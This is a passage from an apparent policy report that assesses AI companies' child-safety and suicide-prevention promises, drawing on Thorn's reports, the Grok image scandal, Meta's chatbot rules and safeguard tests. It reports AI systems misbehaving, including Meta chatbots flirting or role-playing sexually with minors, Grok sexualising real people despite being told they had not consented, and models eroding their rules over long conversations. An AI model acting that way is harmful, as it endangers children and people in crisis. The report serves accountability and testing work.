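The same post's claim of success is much weaker. Thorn cites hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts, millions of warnings and hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC, and concludes that Safety by Design "is effective" when companies apply it rigorously, but these figures cannot support that conclusion. The only count of warnings in the annual report is Civitai's 1.7 million. Google alone sent NCMEC more than a million reports in 2024, but these covered all its platforms and were mostly unconnected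 with generative AI. Companies had also reported more than 100 million files of CSAM in 2023, before the principles existed. To show that the pledge worked, Thorn would need to know what the signatories would have done without it, or at least how they compared with similar companies that never signed.

Thorn also has a commercial interest, because it sells detection software called Safer. OpenAI told Portnoff and Simpson that it uses Safer and Thorn's CSAM classifier, and Stability AI's logo appears among the customers on the product's home page, Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection*. In July 2025 the product site also carried Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an article urging AI companies to adopt the framework. Thorn therefore helps to write the standard, reports on how well companies meet it and sells some of them software for meeting it. The signatories Civitai, Metaphysic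 and Stability AI also helped to write the paper that sets out the recommended measures.

There is no sign that Thorn went easy on its customers. It published a company's list of gaps only if the company agreed, whether or not the company bought its software, and it told readers that it had not verified anything. People who know enough to build detection tools are also among the few who can judge whether a company's safeguards make sense. Thorn's conflict of interest matters most when it recommends specialised CSAM detection, because the advice is technically sound but also helps Thorn sell its software. An assessor can accept the advice without assuming that a company needs Thorn's product. Google has offered other companies free detection tools for years, and OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced another on 16 November 2026.

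### From quarterly reports to an overdue one

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every signatory report every three months. Only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed. The eight larger companies, which had far more staff to write reports, committed only to reporting once a year.

The quarterly reports were useful. In July 2024 Portnoff noted that Civitai did not scan the images produced by the models it hosted, and told the company it would have to. By January 2025 it was scanning them. In October 2024 Civitai and Metaphysic admitted to Portnoff that they had made no further progress. Metaphysic was busy raising money, and Civitai said other work had taken priority. A yearly report would probably have hidden that lull. The quarterly reports also graded each company on every sub-principle, from "not started" to "no current gaps observed", but the annual report left these grades out.

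Thorn has since moved everyone to annual reports. On its progress reports page, it describes the new schedule as applying to "all companies who choose to participate". This is weaker than the original arrangement, in which every signatory agreed to share its progress regularly. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute and still listed transparency reports as one of the three parts of its strategy.

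The first annual report came out about six months after the period it covered. On the same timetable, the second would have appeared in October 2026. In August 2026, Thorn's page listed only the first report, and Thorn does not appear to have published another by early December.

The signatories can still keep their promise to report by publishing on their own websites, so an assessor should look there for reports covering the period after April 2025. The delay is more serious for the smaller companies, because the public learned of their gaps mainly through Thorn's surveys. Thorn's reports still do not show whether Metaphysic began its red teaming, or whether Civitai built the model-testing system it first hoped to have in 2024.

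## Checking child-safety promises from outside the company

An outsider who doubts what a company told Thorn can't legally check by trying to make abuse images. British law is as strict as American law on this, and the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing CSAM is a crime even if AI generated it. Developers face the same restriction. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, says most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods" to find out whether their models can produce it.

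Outsiders have several lawful methods. They can search published training datasets, read leaked documents, sample images that a product has already posted publicly, and study figures from hotlines that take reports of abuse material. They can also run harmless substitute tests, such as checking whether a product will undress a consenting adult in a photo or let a stranger message a teenager's test account.

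### The UK's plan to authorise testers

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting some organisations test AI models. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The bill before Parliament already contained a narrower power to authorise investigations of tools built for making abuse images. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the new version also covers ordinary models that someone might misuse, and that it extends to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

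The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the testing power came into force on 29 June. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers write regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution, but it does not itself permit testing. Parliament must approve those regulations, and the Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers and set conditions for them without a further vote. The regulations may also provide for fees and for fines on testers who break the conditions.

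By early December 2026 ministers did not appear to have made the regulations or authorised anyone. Until they do, a tester who generates an illegal image has no more legal protection than before. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the plan to the House of Lords, acknowledged the risk of prosecution in Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

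The scheme should eventually produce much better evidence, but its value to an assessor depends on details that ministers have yet to settle. If a developer tests its own model and announces that it passed, that is still a self-report. Section 111 does not require testers to publish anything, so a charity could find a serious failure that the public never hears about. A British defence would also not protect a tester from prosecution in the United States, where most of the large developers are based.

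Companies can also decline to take part. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the IWF welcomes the new power but points out that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them", and it wants the law to make testing compulsory before release. Even then, offenders could alter a downloadable model after it had passed, and AISI accepts that checks on the original model cannot fully prevent this.

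### Abuse images in a public training dataset

The best-known outside check on training data came before any of the pledges on AI-generated CSAM. LAION, a German non-profit, had published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. Developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that some of the links led to CSAM.

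Thiel searched LAION's dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without looking at abuse images. LAION had already scored each entry for how likely it was to be unsafe, so he started with the high-scoring entries and had software compare the images with hash lists of known CSAM. Where possible, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and the hash lists contain only known images.

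Any CSAM in a training set is serious, even when it is a tiny share of the entries, as it is here among five billion. The children in the images are victimized again each time someone copies the images, and a model may learn from them. Thiel's study did not measure how much these images had contributed to any model's ability to make new CSAM.

In response, LAION withdrew the dataset and said it had a zero-tolerance policy towards illegal content. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version. Child-protection organisations had helped it remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's study. People who had downloaded the original still had their copies.

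LAION had not signed a child-safety pledge, so it did not break one. The case shows why the Safety by Design principles, launched four months later, begin with training data. Thiel could search LAION-5B because anyone could download it, but the largest AI companies keep most of their training data secret. No outsider can repeat his study on the data behind ChatGPT or Gemini, so the promise to clean training data is among the hardest to check.

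### Meta's internal rules for chatbots

Meta had already signed the Safety by Design principles when Reuters obtained its internal rules for chatbots. The rules, which the reporter Jeff Horwitz described in August 2025, ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. They allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but forbade them to describe sexual acts to a child in role-play or to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

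Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta called the passages "erroneous", but that is a poor description because, according to the document, the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta's spokesman also admitted that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent.

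A rulebook can't show how often the chatbots behaved this way, but an earlier test provides some evidence. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the test manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02%, or one in 5,000, of the answers its chatbots gave to users under 18 over 30 days. Meta did not say how many answers it had counted or how many teenagers had received the sexual ones. If teenagers received 100 million answers in that month, 20,000 of them would have been sexual.

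The *Journal*'s test showed that the product could fail, but Meta's own rulebook allowed some of the romantic conversations. The explicit role-play probably did violate the rules, which would make it a failure of enforcement.

It is less clear whether Meta broke its pledge. The principles commit it to combating abusive content throughout its products, and the wider category they cover includes grooming. A chatbot flirting with a child is very close to grooming, although no adult offender is talking to the child. Meta has a technical defence because it adopted the list "to be applied as appropriate", but it is hard to see how anyone could have thought these rules appropriate. The case is much stronger evidence against Meta than a missing sentence in a progress report.

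In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, which went further than its interim changes of August 2025. Teenagers would still have access to its general assistant. An outsider can check the suspension with a teenager's test account, but can't check the corrected rules as directly, because Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

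### Testing 47 safety tools on Instagram

Some promises to protect children concern ordinary platform features, which outsiders can test without handling illegal material. Meta introduced Instagram's Teen Accounts in September 2024 with automatic limits on who could contact teenagers and what they would see. A year later Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, published a systematic test of these and earlier safety tools with several partners, including Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against harmful marketing and technology aimed at children.

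Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) sets out what Meta promised for each type of harm, then what testers found. Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025, using teen test accounts. In June and July, Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research centre at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him to verify the results.

The testers judged 30 of the 47 tools (64%) ineffective or no longer available. Nine (19%) reduced harm but had limitations, and eight (17%) worked as Meta had described. The San Antonio Observer's *Instagram's 'Deliberate Design Choices' Make It Unsafe for Teens, Report Finds* reports the last result as eight out of 53 features, which would be 15%, but Fairplay's figure of 17% matches the 47 tools tested.

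Instagram's Teen Accounts were supposed to stop adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them, but adults could still do so easily, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. This failure is much harder to excuse than a filter missing some upsetting videos, which is inevitable because software has to judge what each video contains. Blocking these messages only requires checking whether one account follows another.

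Meta called the report "misleading" and "speculative" and said it misrepresented the company's tools. It also said that teenagers with the new protections had seen less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. That may well be true, but the claim rests on Meta's own figures and doesn't show whether each tool works, since unwanted contact could fall on average even if a particular block failed.

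The headline percentage has weaknesses too. It gives every tool equal weight, so a reminder to take a break counts as much as a barrier against adult strangers. It also groups tools that Meta had withdrawn with tools that existed but did not work. An assessor should separate these, because a company can fix a faulty tool but has to explain why it withdrew one. Withdrawing a tool might not be a failure if Meta had replaced it with a better one.

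The sponsors were not neutral, since several campaign for stricter laws and Fairplay used the findings to call for the US Kids Online Safety Act and a stronger Online Safety Act in Britain. The academic check makes the results more credible, although confirmation by a team that had not worked with Béjar would have been better. The best protection against bias is that other people can set up test accounts and repeat the tests.

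Time reported on a separate survey of teenagers' own experiences. Nearly 60% of those who had received unwanted messages said they believed the senders were adults. Meta called that report "deeply subjective", and teenagers can be wrong about a stranger's age. But the survey covers real accounts used over months, unlike a test with a few new accounts.

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would align the content in Teen Accounts with the American PG-13 film rating. This new promise concerned what teenagers see and did not address the finding about messages from adults, so anyone retesting Instagram should score content and messages separately.

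### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, X users began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of other people to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted the edited images, some of which showed children, as public replies, so outsiders could see the failures without a leak.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated 1.8 million sexualised images, but it covered only nine days and counted only images of women.

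The figure for children implies that the sample contained only about 100 sexualised images of children, so sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Even the low end of that range would mean more than 1,700 images a day. Reviewers also had to judge ages by eye, which probably adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. "Sexualised" is a wider category than CSAM, and the estimate does not show how many of the images were illegal.

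xAI answered some reporters with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". X said that it removed illegal content, including CSAM, and suspended the accounts responsible. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, said he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok. His statement does not contradict the estimate, because a picture can sexualise a child without nudity.

X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January 2026 it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. To test Grok lawfully, Reuters then used photographs of its own reporters, all adults who had agreed to take part. The reporters told the chatbot that the people in the pictures had not consented. Rival chatbots refused the same requests, but Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55, and for 29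 of 43 in a second round later that month.

X's new promise concerned Grok's public account, where Reuters found that the flood of images had largely stopped. The failures found within days of the announcement came from the separate Grok chatbot, so they don't show that X broke that promise. Because the subjects were adults, the test can't show whether Grok would still sexualise a child. It does show that telling the chatbot plainly that someone had not consented was not enough to make it refuse.

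xAI was not among the eleven Safety by Design signatories, and it had not joined the White House commitments of 2023 or the 2024 pledge on image-based sexual abuse. Its usage policy prohibited the sexualisation of children, but that was a rule for users. The Grok images were therefore a grave safety failure without being a breach of any of these shared pledges. A scorecard limited to signatories would leave out one of the worst cases of the period, and xAI would look no worse than a company that had never caused any trouble.

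In 2020, five governments consulted six companies, including Twitter (now X), on a set of voluntary principles against online child sexual abuse. To hold X to those principles, an assessor would have to show that the company still accepted them under its new owner. The principles also predate tools that let anyone generate child sexual abuse images from a text prompt.

The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission quickly opened investigations in January. The IWF says the outrage sped up European proposals to ban "nudifying" tools. Regulators can demand internal records that journalists never see, so they may be able to establish what xAI knew about the feature before releasing it.

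### What the hotline figures count

Hotlines see material from many services, including some run by companies that publish nothing about themselves. Their AI-related figures have risen steeply, but how much depends on what they count.

NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM while scanning data it had collected to train its models. These reports counted as AI-related because Amazon planned to train models on the data, so they do not show that AI made the images or that AI-generated abuse images surged in 2025.

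As a Safety by Design signatory, Amazon had promised to find and report such material. It said it had removed the material before training and had deliberately set its scan to flag too much rather than too little. The huge number of reports is therefore some evidence that Amazon was keeping its promise. But NCMEC said Amazon had not told it where the images came from, so the police could do little with the reports. Amazon met the wording of the promise but protected children much less than it could have.

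The IWF's figures are narrower because its analysts examine the material themselves. The table combines numbers from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published percentage, and the last row is a subtraction that assumes the total includes all the videos.

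| Realistic AI-generated CSAM found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images only | About 7,030 | 4,586 | Down about 35% |

Reports of a 14%, 154% or more than 26,000% increase would all be accurate. The number of still images apparently fell, perhaps because offenders switched to video or because analysts found fewer large collections. A single collection can change the count substantially. AISI cites an IWF study that found 3,512 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets showing the same child.

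The Guardian's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability* (November 2025) gave an increase in reports from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. That 199 is more than the 193 in the table for all of 2024, so the two series must use different definitions, probably because the table's newer series counts only realistic material.

Young people's own reports are another kind of evidence. British under-18s can report nude or sexual images of themselves to get help removing them. According to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, 420 of these reports in the first half of 2026 involved images the child believed were faked or manipulated. There were 397 in all of 2025. These numbers don't depend on how hard analysts search, but they do depend on how many children know about the service. Some of the images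 may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

These totals can't show which company broke a promise, because an abuse image on a forum rarely carries reliable information about the tool that made it. The image may have come from a model that an offender adapted, and offenders sell such models to one another, according to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. The model's original developer may have signed a pledge, refused to sign one, or released the model years before any pledge existed. Even if all eleven Safety by Design signatories kept every promise from now on, the totals could still rise because of models that people have already downloaded.

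A hotline can sometimes connect an image to a product. In January 2026, IWF analysts found criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made the images with Grok. This is a useful lead, but it relies on offenders' claims, and only xAI's records could confirm it. If hotlines routinely recorded which tool appeared to have made each image and how strong the evidence was, assessors could at least see which products came up repeatedly.

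The totals may also rise soon because of new Ofcom rules. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules will require large platforms to look for previously unknown CSAM in content that users share publicly. They take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, and a jump in reports that spring could mean that the rules are working.

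## What chatbot companies promised on suicide and self-harm

By early December 2026, AI developers did not appear to have made any joint pledge on suicide and self-harm like the elections accord or the Safety by Design principles. Assessors must therefore judge each company by the wording of its own promises.

### The nearest things to a shared standard

The closest joint effort is Safe Online Standards, a voluntary rating scheme that the Mental Health Coalition, a nonprofit, launched in February 2026. *Mental Health Coalition Launches Teen Safety Ratings for Online Platforms* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) names Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap, Roblox, Pinterest and Discord among the scheme's supporters, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to chatbot characters. It has about two dozen standards, and companies submit documents about their policies and tools for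 outsiders to evaluate, according to Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system*. The standards cover how social media, games and other platforms protect users aged 13 to 19, including from suicide and self-harm content. Standards for content suit a video feed better than a chatbot, which writes its own replies.

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies asking for commitments on chatbot safety by 16 January, according to HMP Global's *US state attorneys-general demand better AI safeguards* (2026). The letter was only a request, like Senator Warner's letter on elections.

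The most direct attempt at a common standard came from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose 145 partners include AI companies. In March 2026 it brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices for a two-day workshop on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with clinicians, crisis services and people who had been suicidal. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* announced plans for a permanent advisory group and three to five agreed best practices. Three months later, its *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* concluded that "the infrastructure for coordinated action does not yet exist". In October, the International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* still listed guidance for technology companies among its taskforce's work in progress.

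*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), the primer written for that workshop, is the best overview of current practice. It relies mostly on published company policies and conversations with people in the field, so much of its information about the companies is self-reported. Participants could not attribute workshop remarks to anyone without consent, so outsiders can't tell which company defended which practice.

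### From promise to launch

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The same day, researchers at the RAND Corporation published a study in which they called for "further refinement" in how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about suicide (Fortune, 2025). Chatbot companies made their main promises in the following weeks.

| Promised | Company | Measure | Deadline | Launched |
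|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Meta | Chatbots stop discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers | None | In place by early September, according to Meta |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts | Within a month | 29 September 2025 |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI | Conversations showing acute distress move to a more capable model | "Soon" | By October 2025, according to OpenAI |
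| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI | Connections to trusted contacts | 2025 if possible | 7 May 2026 |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI | Age prediction | None at first, then "the coming months" | In use by August 2026 |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chats for under-18s | 25 November 2025 | Began by the deadline |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens | Same day; 8 September in Australia | Began 18 August 2026 |

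Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, dismissed OpenAI's September announcement as "vague promises to do better", according to Claims Journal. That was unfair to the parental controls, which were specific and launched in 27 days, within the deadline. His criticism was fairer about the rest of the announcement. OpenAI had named trusted contacts as one of four priorities and previewed its work for the 120 days ending on 31 December 2025, but the trusted contacts feature launched more than four months after that date. The delay did not break a promise, because OpenAI had committed only to "a focused effort" to launch as many improvements as possible that year.

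Meta has since added to its interim chatbot rules. In July 2026 it announced that it would notify parents whose children discuss self-harm with its chatbot, as Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026) reported. The next month a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Anyone assessing Meta's pledges now has to work out which of its safeguards are still voluntary.

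Character.AI made the most drastic promise, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats and be limited to two hours a day until then. It had already introduced parental controls in March, before OpenAI did, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) covered the October change together with an update to ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI had trained with mental health experts to calm conversations and steer people towards help.

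A year later, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy while facing what Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) called a wave of claims over teenagers' mental health and suicides. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company is still operating while it looks for a buyer, and that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, argues that the technology will probably stay in use under licence. A buyer or licensee that let minors back in would not be breaking any promise of its own, so an assessor should check whether the new owner has adopted the old pledge.

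OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens the same day it announced it, for free and paid personal accounts, with Australia due three weeks later, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). OpenAI promised that the chatbot would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also began publishing under-18 safety results in its system cards, the documents that describe each model's testing. But NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported that outside testers found most of the safeguards didn't work. OpenAI disputes that finding.

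### Detecting risk

A self-harm safeguard starts with software that scores a message for signs that the writer is at risk, and the system responds if the score passes a threshold. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, all the companies they examined filter at least individual messages. Explicit statements of intent are fairly easy to recognise, but hints are harder. Feeling like a burden or cut off from other people can be a warning sign, but many people who say they feel this way are not suicidal.

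The company has to choose the threshold for flagging users. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also produces more false alarms, which are a serious problem with so many users. Bentley et al. (2026) cite OpenAI's report that roughly 1.2 million users a week indicate a suicidal plan or intent to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million, so this is about one user in 750. If a detector recognised 90% of these people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly each week and nine million by mistake.

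A company can reasonably set a low threshold for showing a helpline and a much higher one for contacting somebody, because nine million unnecessary crisis banners might be tolerable but that many unnecessary messages to relatives would not be. A single "detection rate" therefore means little unless the company also states which response it refers to.

Risk can also build up over many messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Software can examine the whole conversation, several conversations, or everything an account has done. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards are harder to maintain in long conversations, where a user may gradually get the model to break its rules. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

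Memory of earlier chats could help a system notice that someone is getting worse. It also requires the company to store intimate information about a person's health, usually without the legal protection that medical records have. Saltz and Leibowicz add that memory can carry a user's delusions from one conversation into the next and deepen dependence on the chatbot. A company that promises to "detect distress" should therefore specify how much of a user's history it examines.

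Clinicians disagree about how far to sort people by suicide risk. Past self-harm and past suicide attempts are the strongest predictors, but a chatbot usually has no information about either. Even with a full history, prediction is poor. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Someone labelled "low-risk" may act on suicidal thoughts soon afterwards, and a "high-risk" label can lead to an unnecessary and harmful hospital stay. Risk also rises and falls, sometimes within one conversation, so a single score can be out of date minutes later.

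### Choosing a reply

The simplest response is a hard stop, in which the chatbot refuses to continue and refers the user to a crisis line. It is predictable and easy to test, and it prevents the model from saying something dangerous later in the conversation. But the user may feel dismissed, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis can itself be a harm.

Alternatively, a chatbot can keep talking with the person, acknowledging their pain, asking about their safety and encouraging them to contact somebody. OpenAI's approach includes "grounding" exercises, which direct a person's attention to their immediate surroundings. But a model built to please may agree with a user's hopelessness. A good therapist takes the pain seriously while gently questioning the conclusion that nothing can improve, which is difficult for chatbots. Partly for this reason, Anthropic runs automated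 tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users.

Experts have given the companies conflicting advice. Common Sense Media wants developers either to fix the weaknesses in their chatbots' mental health support or to disable it entirely for teenagers. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation asks that systems never discuss methods of self-harm, even in role play, and redirect the user to real-world help every time. Ateev Mehrotra, a co-author of the RAND study, warned in FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* that cautious lawyers might decide a chatbot should refuse any question containing the word suicide, and said "that's not what we want". For a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, four licensed mental health professionals listed good crisis responses, including an invitation to continue the conversation.

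These positions are close, because nobody in this debate defends giving out dangerous information, and a chatbot can refuse to provide it and still stay in the conversation. The main dispute is whether a chatbot should offer anything resembling therapy, especially to a teenager. The case for keeping the conversation open seems stronger for people who have no other help, and by some counts more than half of those with mental health conditions never seek treatment. But this depends on the model responding well. Therapists teach people who self-injure without suicidal intent other ways of coping with emotion, and may plan in more detail for a crisis with people who have suicidal thoughts. A chatbot may not be able to tell which it is dealing with.

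Meta could fully keep its promise not to discuss self-harm with teenagers and still give replies that many clinicians would criticise. An assessor should therefore record separately whether the company kept its promise and whether the promise was a good one.

A product may also behave differently from its published policy. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise Google's policy as redirecting high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. But in an example they collected in February 2026, Gemini answered a message about self-harm at length and suggested several coping techniques. The policy may apply only above a certain level of risk, or Gemini may not follow it consistently.

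### Crisis lines and more capable models

Nearly every major chatbot shows a crisis line, as search engines have done for more than a decade. In the United States this is usually 988, a 24-hour line that people can call or text. Anthropic uses a classifier for suicide and self-harm that triggers a banner in Claude showing the number, regardless of what the model writes. Meta's Llama models come with a separate safety filter, but companies that build the models into their own products can decide whether to use it, so an assessor can't judge those products by Meta's promises about its own chatbots.

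A false alarm at this step does little harm, although frequent banners may teach people to ignore them. The larger problem is that many people won't call. Some fear that the helpline will send the police or that they will be hospitalized against their will. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which a helper connects the person directly to someone who can offer more care. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found this more effective than an electronic referral. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected users in danger directly to human support.

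OpenAI's other promise for all users was to switch conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In the company's own tests, reasoning models had followed safety rules more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

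This safeguard depends on how accurately its detector identifies the conversations that need it. Switching models overrides the user's choice of model, may slow the reply, and can change the chatbot's tone just when someone has confided in it. Outsiders will also struggle to verify the switch, since a better reply doesn't prove that a different model wrote it. OpenAI could let them check by displaying the name of the model that answered.

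### Human review

Before OpenAI contacts anyone, a small team of specially trained people reviews the conversation that its software flagged. This removes some false alarms, but it means that strangers at the company read messages that may be very private. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of less than an hour for reviewing these notifications. That is fast for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but somebody in immediate danger may need help sooner.

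Reviewers could also call emergency services. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later it said it was working out when to contact the police, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

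Clinicians have a legal and ethical duty to intervene when a patient is in immediate danger, while chatbot companies have no equivalent duty. But a police visit can be dangerous, particularly for people from minorities at higher risk of police violence, and fear of one stops some people from telling anyone they are in danger. If OpenAI adopts such a policy, it should tell users about it before they are in crisis.

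### Alerting a parent or a friend

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) shows why companies send alerts. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. An alert can reach someone who knows the person and can go to them.

OpenAI's alerts for adults depend on consent. An adult user nominates one trusted person, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. If reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without a transcript. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The alerts can't help anyone who never nominates a contact, and the most isolated people may be the least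 likely to nominate one.

Teenagers have less choice, because their alerts go to the parent whose account is linked to theirs. This is sensible in most families, but a teenager may be in distress because a parent is violent, or because they fear what will happen if their family learns that they are gay. An alert could then lead to punishment or worse. Withholding the transcript keeps the details private, but the parent still learns that the teenager has been talking about self-harm, and may demand to see the conversation.

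OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise false alarms, and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. That default is reasonable when the parent is safe but much less so when the parent is not, and a reviewer who sees only a chat may be unable to tell. OpenAI could reduce the risk by letting teenagers nominate a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and by having reviewers look for signs of abuse before sending an alert. Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that sends none, which would reduce the number of alerts without making anybody safer.

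### Estimating age

All the protections for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers. Asking for a date of birth is easy and collects little data, but a child can lie. Anthropic asks users to confirm that they are over 18, so it promises no version for teenagers. OpenAI accepts users from age 13 and relies on both the age they give and age-prediction software.

Such software will make mistakes in both directions. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult loses the stronger protections, while an adult mistaken for a teenager gets a restricted product and has to prove their age to leave it, which may mean handing over more personal information. OpenAI promised to apply the teenage settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age. This favours safety, but the number of adults affected depends on how much uncertainty triggers those settings.

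Age prediction also can't produce an alert by itself, because OpenAI has nobody to notify until a parent links an account. As Semafor pointed out, teenagers have little incentive to give their real age or connect a parent. This is probably especially true of teenagers with the most to hide from their parents, so the alerts may miss many of those OpenAI built them for.

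## Testing whether self-harm safeguards work

Outsiders can test a self-harm safeguard lawfully and cheaply by opening an account with a teenager's age, writing what a teenager in crisis might write, and recording what the chatbot does. On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published the most detailed public test so far of OpenAI's promises. Its testers had already spent five weeks on ChatGPT when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, so they could try the same prompts before and after the launch.

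### Accounts, prompts and reviewers

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts in two rounds, about half from 13 July to 17 August and the rest from 25 August to 28 September. It used accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17. Some accounts were free and some paid, and only some were linked to a parent's account. Testers mostly kept the default settings, as most families probably would.

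The test centered on 390 prompts about mental health. Before the testers ran them, three child and adolescent psychiatrists picked the 201 that called for a crisis resource in the reply, so that seeing a weak reply could not influence their choice. Testers scored every reply for whether it named a crisis hotline, referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional, pointed to a general medical resource, or encouraged them to tell a trusted adult. A panel of four clinicians separately judged the quality of the replies.

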